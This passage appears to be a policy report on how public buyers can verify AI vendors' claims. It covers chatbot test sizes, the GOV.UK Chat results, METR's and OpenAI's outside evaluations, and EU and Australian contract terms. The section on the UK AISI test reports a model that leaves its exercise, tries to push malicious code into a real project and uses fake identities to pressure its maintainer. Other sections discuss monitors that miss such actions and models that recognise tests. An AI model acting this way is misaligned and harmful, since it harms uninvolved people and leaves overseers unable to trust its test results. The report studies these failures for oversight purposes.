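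Allowing no severe errors would also fail many good chatbots. A chatbot with a severe error rate of only 0.2% would have about a 55% chance of answering 300 questions without one. If the city asked 628 questions and allowed two severe errors, the same chatbot would pass about 87% of the time, and the city could make the same claim about the 1% rate. This would be fairer to the vendor, but it would take about twice the work.

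These figures, like those for regression tests, assume independent questions, so rewording a question does not add to the 300. Questions on the same law may also not be independent. If officials wrote five similar questions on each of 60 laws, and the chatbot tended to get all five right or all five wrong, the effective number of questions would be closer to 60 than 300. A test with no errors would then support only an error rate below about 5%. The figures also assume that the markers judge the answers correctly and that the system does not change after the test.

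The questions must also resemble what residents ask, which conflicts with starting from a list of laws. A random sample of enquiries will contain many questions about opening hours and may include none about lockouts. The city therefore needs two sets of questions. A random sample of 300 real enquiries would give it an error rate for ordinary use. A second set covering every law on the list would show whether the chatbot gets the most serious matters right, but not how often it makes errors in ordinary use.

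Detecting a bad chatbot is much easier than certifying a good one. If 5% of answers contained severe errors, a test of 50 questions would reveal at least one such error about 92% of the time, so New York could have learned a lot from a test that small.

The full random sample would not have been expensive either. If officials spent 20 minutes writing each of 300 questions and agreeing on its answer, and three minutes marking each of 900 answers, the work would take 145 hours. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $11,000, or 2% of what the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost. A test of 3,000 questions would cost about $109,000, which is harder to justify for a pilot. For a service that needs an error rate below 0.1%, it may be cheaper to have staff check the answers before anyone acts on them.

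### How the UK tested GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) was building a similar chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, at about the same time. The chatbot answers questions using guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website. GDS published results at several stages, along with what it decided to do next.

| Stage | Users | Main result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, late 2023 | Staff, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited | Nearly 70% found answers useful, but accuracy was too low for GOV.UK | Improve it and keep testing |
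| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions | Some unclear questions got no answer | Let the chatbot ask for clarification |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 people, 2,670 questions | Answered 88% of questions within its scope, by GDS's latest figure | Release it to all users of the GOV.UK app |
| Soft launch, March 26, 2026 | More than 7,800 people, 15,000 questions | Performance matched the pilot | Official launch on May 14 |

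The first decision is probably the most instructive. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that most users liked the chatbot, which could have been a reason to launch it, but experts who checked a sample of answers found that they weren't accurate enough. GDS also noticed that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small business services, understood the same danger and told a panel shortly before The Markup's investigation that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

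For the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service (GDS) had tax authority experts score the chatbot's answers, and compared them with reference answers by its own writers, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). GDS admitted users from a waiting list, so it could limit how many people an error reached.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) counts a GOV.UK Chat answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, so an answer that covers only part of a question fails. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the score on this measure rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits both its data scientists and better models. It had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude, and the figures do not show how much of the gain came from that change.

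The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including completeness, reliability and whether answers stick to the retrieved pages. GDS required each change to improve at least one without making the others worse. It also ruled out fixes aimed at individual questions, because they would not carry over to the rest of the government's guidance. New York's repairs after the press reports may have been fixes of this kind.

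The British evidence also has gaps. If the pilot rates held during the soft launch and every question was within scope, about 1,300 of the answers to the first 15,000 questions fell short of GDS's standard. GDS says inaccurate answers are often just incomplete, but its posts do not report how many could have led someone to break a rule or miss a payment. The posts also give no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether a score of 85% would have stopped the launch. GDS built the chatbot and organised most of the marking itself, although the UK AI Security Institute helped with safety checks before release.

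GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot during the two pilots. The formula above would put the success rate of such attempts below about 0.6%, but it fits attacks poorly. One user may have made dozens of similar attempts, and a skilled attacker would learn from each failure.

### Which tests to share and which to run locally

A shared test is useful only if what it covers is the same for every agency. The table divides the work by kind of claim.

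| Claim | Shared test | The agency's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | General skills, such as reading long documents or admitting that a source lacks the answer | Its own laws, fees and forms, on the finished system |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Requests that no public service should help with | Sensitive but legitimate enquiries in its field |
| Resistance to attack | Skilled attacks on the model and common products | Its own documents and tools, with specialist help if the system can act or see private data |
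| Limits on dangerous capabilities | All of it, by a national body | None |
| Company process | One review by an evaluator with inside access | A check that the review covers the product on offer |

How much local testing an agency should do depends on the stakes. Fifty questions may be enough for a tool that drafts internal notes, because staff will read the notes. A public chatbot needs the 300-question sample and the list of laws. If an error could change someone's legal status, even 3,000 questions before launch are not enough, and the agency also has to keep checking real cases.

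The UK Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum cases and may not be checking enough of the summaries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found in October 2026 that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Error rates in the sampled cases were higher than in the pilot. Open Rights Group is a campaign group that opposes much of this use of AI, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a pilot's error rate will hold.

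Even a large city has to prioritize which tools to test. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI, 2026) counted 86 algorithmic tools at 19 city agencies in 2025. Giving each the 145-hour test would take one person about seven years of working time, though many are not chatbots and some carry little risk. A central office could supply the testing software, the marking guide and the attack tests, and leave the questions to the agencies that know the rules. It should also check a sample of the results. OTI told the city council in 2024 that it had no way to independently verify everything agencies report about their tools, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

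A small town might have perhaps three days of a clerk's time for testing. That is enough for 50 questions in three wordings each, at the same rates as before. A result with no severe errors would support only the claim that the severe error rate is below about 6%, so the town could reject a bad product but could not show that a good one is safe. Towns in the same state could test more thoroughly by sharing questions, because many of the rules their businesses ask about, such as those on sales tax and the minimum wage, are state or federal law. A state agency or an association of towns could maintain 250 questions on those rules, and each town would add 50 on its own rules for parking, waste and permits.

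A town can also buy a chatbot that gives preset answers, which is easier to check. New York's youth department has one that answers questions about its programmes and averages 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State (2026). That is nearly as many in a day as the MyCity chatbot received in two months of 2025, although the two may count requests differently. If a town's chatbot has 150 preset answers, the clerk can read them all in a day or two and correct any that are wrong. The clerk would still have to test whether the software picks the right answer, and residents with unusual questions would have to phone the town hall.

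## Evidence from independent evaluators: METR and the UK AI Security Institute

An agency's own tests, like the ones New York could have run, cannot verify claims about limits on dangerous capabilities or about what happens inside the company. For those, an agency needs evidence from outsiders to whom the vendor has given access, or from a government body that can test models in ways ordinary customers cannot. In the second half of 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department, both published findings about Anthropic that no purchasing agency could have produced.

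### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release, as METR did with Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a model may do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo does external testing itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about procedures is hard to dispute.

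METR investigated the pace of Anthropic's research in much more depth than it tested Opus 5.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

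One claim METR checked, from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, was that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

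METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public version of the report described the factor as below two. This matched Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who could compare the two versions of the report could have found the difference in wording.

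METR roughly estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times, and its team was not unanimous. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and a public buyer should do the same when a vendor quotes its employees on productivity.

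Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered, and the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

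Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds and added that the material was commercially sensitive. METR did not endorse that reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it could be used to justify redacting embarrassing evidence as easily as harmless evidence, so an outsider can conclude little from the redactions. A government is in a somewhat better position than the public because it can ask to read the redacted evidence in confidence before a large purchase.

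### The terms OpenAI gave its four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access as well. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on two assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

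| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, including questions it could not assess |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its researchers and software, inside OpenAI | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
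| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); later, monitoring | Versions of the model saved during that run, with records of its behaviour | Its findings, on OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, on released models only |

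These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible but notes that the announcement leaves out Altman's stronger promise.

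The redaction terms are reasonable on paper. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter, since Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. If an employee described a monitoring failure, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

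The restriction on what Transluce can report publicly about internal models could matter to agencies even though they cannot buy those models yet. If Transluce found a fault in an internal model in January and OpenAI then released the model, an agency signing a contract in March might not know about the fault because Transluce's public report could not mention it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, so at least someone outside management will see them. It will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

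None of this work can support a bid yet. Transluce's six-week period ends in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's four-month period ends around March, not counting redactions or delays. If a vendor mentions the four assessors in a bid this winter, the agency should ask which of them have reported any results.

### The UK institute's test in July 2026

In AISI's July hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. It had also switched off the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts on its general products.

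AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes the most serious run. The model acted outside the simulated network, trying to get malicious code into a real software project and using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

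Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge by several models and listed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic called the conduct in the most serious run "a severe form of dishonesty".

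One possible explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation, since it referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". AISI tested this by replaying the run. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

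With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs, a 12% failure rate that would still be unacceptable in a human system administrator.

Mistaken identity therefore explains only part of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants.

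Six of the seven models in the replays, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The finding is less secure for three of the six (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1), because the gap between what they said and what they did was not clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models did better. The models might be better trained, or they might recognize tests more often. AISI suspects that recognizing tests explains some of Opus 5.5's improvement. METR is independently reviewing the transcripts, which may help settle the question.

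### What the incident means for a government purchase

The 21% figure comes from a test in which AISI gave the model a hacking task, an open internet connection and no cybersecurity filters, so it does not estimate how often a government's own assistant would misbehave. AISI has acknowledged that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Switching the filters off is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A benefits office whose assistant drafts letters and has no access to other software faces little risk from this failure.

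An agency that buys a coding agent, or an assistant that can send emails and open accounts, has more reason to worry. Filters that look for hacking might have stopped the malicious code, but they would not necessarily stop a model from deceiving someone to finish an ordinary task. The underlying fault was that the model could correctly state the limits when asked but did not follow them during a long task. AISI's results do not show how often this happens in office work, but they are a good reason to restrict what an agent can access instead of relying on instructions. AISI drew the same lesson for its own test systems.

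The replays also show a weakness in the common test of asking a model what it would do. If a buyer had asked Mythos 5 how it would handle a task that required deceiving a member of the public, it would probably have given a reassuring answer. To learn how an agent behaves, the buyer has to give it the whole task, with the real tools connected to harmless copies of the agency's systems, and examine what it does.

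Vendors' claims about monitoring need similar caution. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that, in an earlier incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A vendor may truthfully state in a system card that it monitors its agents, even if its monitoring would miss such actions.

Anthropic has also replaced Mythos 5 since the test. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its later replays, but agencies cannot assume that AISI has examined every new Claude model before release.

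### When a model recognises the test

Test recognition, in which a model detects that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it infers that someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation matters. Mythos 5's reasoning about the maintainer roughly followed the second pattern.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of three companies' families did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and several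 newer Claude models have been released since.

This measures an ability that the researchers asked for, which a model may not use unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) addresses that question more directly by looking inside six models, and finds that all of them internally separate test prompts from real ones. But a model may represent the difference without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The effect on behaviour probably varies a good deal between models and tasks.

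Models' ability to recognise tests is already limiting what specialists can find out. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its replay results because the model recognised the simulation too often for the researchers to trust the outcome. Agencies therefore have no replay result for one of the models they are most likely to be considering now.

The effect on a buyer's own test could be large. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the questions and never fails on those. A true failure rate of p would then show up in the results as p × (1 − r). As the New York example showed, 300 questions without a failure normally support a failure rate below 1%. If r is 80%, only about 60 of the questions tested the model, and the same clean result supports only a rate below about 5%. An agency has no good way to measure r, and a real model is unlikely to be so consistent, but the calculation shows why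 a clean result deserves some suspicion.

Recognising a test does not give a model information it lacks, such as the fee for a street-vending licence, so results on factual accuracy should still be fairly reliable. Results on refusals, honesty and respect for limits are more vulnerable, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than it otherwise would.

An agency can make its tests harder to recognise:

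- keep the spelling mistakes and missing details in questions taken from real enquiries
- send them through the same channel and account type as ordinary work, without labels such as "test case 14"
- slip some into live traffic, if nobody will act on the answers
- compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a sample of real conversations that staff have marked.

If a model does noticeably worse in real conversations than in tests, it may have recognized the tests, or the test questions may have been too easy. Either way, the agency should trust the results from real conversations. Small agencies may have an advantage in writing realistic tests, since a clerk's saved emails probably look much more natural than an office simulated by a specialist.

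### Checks before relying on an outside report

If a vendor attaches an outside report to its bid, a contracting officer should establish six facts before relying on the report. The table lists them for the two reports above.

| Check | METR on Anthropic | AISI on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same version? | Covers the company's pace of research, not a product | Mythos 5, since replaced; the replays include some newer models |
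| Same configuration? | Does not apply | No: filters off, long hacking task, internet access in the original test |
| Who paid? | METR took no payment; Anthropic supplied free computing | AISI is a government body |
| Who could edit? | METR controlled the conclusions; Anthropic could redact non-public information | AISI wrote the report after sharing and discussing findings with Anthropic |
| What is missing? | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Names and other sensitive details |
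| How old is it? | Work ended on October 29, 2026 | Original test in July 2026; replays published in October |

A vendor could truthfully cite both reports, but neither would help much with an ordinary purchase. An agency buying a writing assistant would learn little from METR's finding about research speed. AISI's report would be quite relevant to an agency buying a coding agent, provided the agency asks the vendor what has changed since Mythos 5.

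If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, a six-month-old report on their capabilities may be as outdated as a year-old one used to be. An agency could set an age limit in the solicitation, for example by accepting reports older than six months only if the vendor confirms in writing that the model version and safeguards have not changed.

### Capture, cost and liability

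Critics of this evidence worry first about capture. Evaluators need the companies' permission for any access, and one that publishes harsh findings might not get it again. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says these companies have given it access and computing resources. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

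The evaluators' record is better than this suggests. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Its criticisms included the company's reliance on a small staff survey. Anthropic nonetheless announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. However, this evidence covers one company over several months, and outsiders cannot know which findings, if any, an evaluator softened before publishing.

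Companies can also avoid bad results by choosing which models to submit. Evaluators can address this by examining companies on a schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took this approach, examining each participant's most capable internal models regardless of its release plans. The participants still decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.

Outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluator reports. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. An internal review might eventually have found those transcripts, but Anthropic had already disclosed the first three cases.

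Independent evaluation may be too expensive for a single agency, but cost is a weak objection for a government. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take about two person-years. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, the two projects cost roughly $160,000 and $600,000. The larger figure is 0.3% of one of the $200 million agreements that the US Defense Department signed in 2025. A town could not afford that, but one assessment serves every buyer of the same model, and a central purchasing body could pay for it from the fees it already charges. If buyers paid, evaluators would also depend less on donors and on free computing from the companies they examine.

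The last objection is that evaluators aren't accountable to the buyer. An agency that relies on METR's published report has no contract with METR, and would probably have no claim against it if the report were wrong. Evaluators could answer that they publish for everyone without charge, and would publish much less if they had to insure against every reader's losses. They also depend on what the company shows them, so it would be odd to hold them responsible for evidence they never saw.

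An agency is better off holding the vendor liable. It can require the vendor by contract to confirm that an attached report covers the version and configuration being delivered, disclose any other outside assessments from the past year, and tell the agency if the evaluator corrects or withdraws its findings. An agency making a large enough purchase could instead hire the evaluator itself and define the evaluator's duties, but the vendor would still have to agree to give the evaluator access.

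## Contract clauses and legal duties in the European Union and Australia

AI companies voluntarily give METR and Apollo Research inside access. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to produce some of the same evidence, but most of it goes to a regulator. A European public buyer therefore relies on both the Act, which applies mainly to the developer, and its own contract, which binds only the firm that signed it. The Australian government has written contract terms on the same subjects, with more detail on model changes.

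### What developers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required developers that offer such a model in the EU to keep technical documentation. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can request this documentation. Developers must also give information about the model to firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

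The authorities can see much more about a model than the firms that build on it. The documentation for authorities covers design choices, training methods, computing power and, for the most powerful models, evaluation results. The minimum list for firms building on the model includes permitted uses, versions, licence, input formats, and the type and origin of the training data, but not test results. Those firms must also get enough information to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". They could argue that this includes failure rates, but the developer may still protect trade secrets, and the two sides could disagree about what must be disclosed.

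Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft and attack. These duties cover dangerous capabilities and company processes, the claims that are hardest for a buyer to check, but no article requires developers to give buyers the results.

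| Evidence | AI Office | Firm building on the model | Agency using the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical documentation | On request | No | No |
| Information for building on the model | On request | Yes | Only if the integrator passes it on |
| Summary of training content | Public | Public | Public |
| Evaluations of systemic risk | Yes | No general right | A public summary at most |
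| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | No | No |

### The code of practice and the AI Office

To show that they comply, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code includes a standard form that shows whether each item of information is for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model. Developers that sign the code promise to answer those firms' reasonable follow-up questions, normally within 14 days. For each model with systemic risk, they send the AI Office a report on its risks and tests, and generally have outside evaluators test the model. They publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

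By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with the Act. A buyer can ask bidders whether the developer signed the code and, if so, which chapters. It can also ask for the part of the form meant for firms building on the model, which should take the vendor little work to provide because it already exists.

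Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to fix it, and withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July expanded the office's enforcement role. Firms that build on a model may formally complain to the AI Office about its developer, but an agency that only uses the finished system has to complain to its national authority.

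The AI Office must protect developers' confidential information, so an agency is unlikely to see the office's files. The office's powers may still make developers' public claims somewhat more reliable. METR found a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, and a regulator that can demand the private version of such a report could find a similar gap.

### High-risk uses and the buyer's own duties

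The Act places heavier duties on high-risk uses, such as deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the law firm Cooley reports took effect on July 27, postponed them. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits. For about a year, an agency that signs a contract today must therefore rely mainly on that contract for its evidence. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, so a ministry planning a launch in 2027 needs legal advice on which date applies.

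Once the duties start, the vendor of a high-risk system will have to test it and state its accuracy in the instructions for use, which the buyer is entitled to receive. The vendor will also have to keep a full technical file for the authorities, but the buyer is not entitled to that file.

The buyer will also have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Before first use, a public body must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the result. It would struggle to do this well without good evidence from the vendor. For example, a ministry can't estimate how many families might lose money if it doesn't know how often an assistant wrongly recommends refusing a claim.

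An assistant that only answers general questions about benefits is probably not high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Such an assistant must still tell people that they are dealing with AI, and AKOS points out that the July amendments did not postpone this duty.

### When a buyer takes on a developer's duties

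A public body can become responsible for a model by changing it enough. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* describes the Commission's early proposals for distinguishing a new model from a modified version. In its final guidelines of July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold, which a modification meets if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the buyer cannot find out that figure and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

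Few agencies will come close. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Suppose a ministry further trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 20,000 old case files of 5,000 tokens each. D is then 100 million, and C is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸, or 6 × 10¹⁹. The threshold is about 55,000 times higher.

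It is much easier to become responsible for a system. Under Article 25, a buyer takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The buyer doesn't have to train anything, so a ministry may take on these duties just by instructing a general writing assistant it has bought to score benefit claims. The original vendor must then provide documents and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Buyers should therefore check the vendor's usage policy for such a statement before putting a product to a new use.

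The Act places most duties on the "provider", a term that also covers a body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name could therefore be the provider from the first day. Before signing, it should settle with the integrator which of them is the provider, because the provider will need information from the developer.

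### Model clauses for public buyers

The law gives buyers little evidence directly, so the contract has to provide most of it. The European Commission's *MCC-AI-High-Risk* (2025) is a set of model clauses for buying high-risk systems. A buyer can attach it to the main agreement as a schedule. The Commission prepared it for a network of public buyers and states that it is not an official position. The privacy association IAPP confirms that no public or private body has to use it. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also includes a light version for other uses and a commentary.

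Australia also published its clauses in March 2025. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), the drafters considered the EU clauses. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract that builds on the Australian clauses. It has one set of AI terms for off-the-shelf products and another for systems that the seller also configures or develops. The agency offers it as guidance and advises buyers to tailor it with a lawyer.

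| Subject | EU, high-risk version | Australian template |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Supplier tests before delivery, in the buyer's environment if asked | Seller tests, and the buyer may run its own tests |
| Documents | Test logs and signed test reports | Safety and training-data records, as an option |
| Audit | Once a year, and after a substantial modification | On reasonable notice |
| Cost of audit | Buyer pays its auditor, and the supplier's reasonable costs unless it finds a breach | Each side normally pays its own |
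| Model changes | New assessment and documents if the change is substantial | 90 days' notice and a new acceptance test |
| Return to an old version | No term | Optional, for configured or custom systems |
| Faults | Supplier must correct them at once, or by the buyer's deadline after an audit | Seller must submit a repair plan within five days of a request |

The EU clauses require tests "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the parties must agree on a pass mark before anyone sees a result. This would have prevented much of New York's argument over its chatbot's accuracy. But the supplier both runs the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The clauses do not expressly give the buyer the right to run a held-out test. A buyer could try to use the audit clause, which covers any "type of inspection", but adding a sentence that grants the right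 would be safer.

The standard text gives Australian buyers that right. The template also requires the seller to keep the buyer's inputs confidential, protect them from third parties and not merge them into an AI system unless the contract provides for that. This should protect secret test questions, although an integrator can comply only if the developer that receives the questions accepts similar terms.

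The EU clauses are stronger on documentation than the Australian ones. The technical documentation must be good enough for the buyer or a third party to assess compliance, and it must explain how the supplier used other companies' models and on what contractual terms. Buyers can also publish the conclusions of an audit. In Australia, a buyer that omits the optional clause on AI records would have to rely on general audit rights and might have to argue that a safety report is relevant to the contract. But Australian agencies can share a seller's confidential information with other national government bodies that agree to protect it, so one agency's review could serve many others. This is less certain under the US rules.

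An optional Australian warranty deals with safety claims more directly than the EU clauses do. The seller promises that its cloud service will match what it told the buyer during the purchase and what it has claimed publicly, for example on its website. If Carahsoft had given this warranty, its page advertising the wrong security level for Claude could have put it in breach. The warranty covers only the seller's own statements, so an integrator would not be answerable for the claims in a developer's system card unless it had repeated them. A buyer can make the integrator answerable for the card's important figures by listing them in the contract.

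### Model changes under the two sets of clauses

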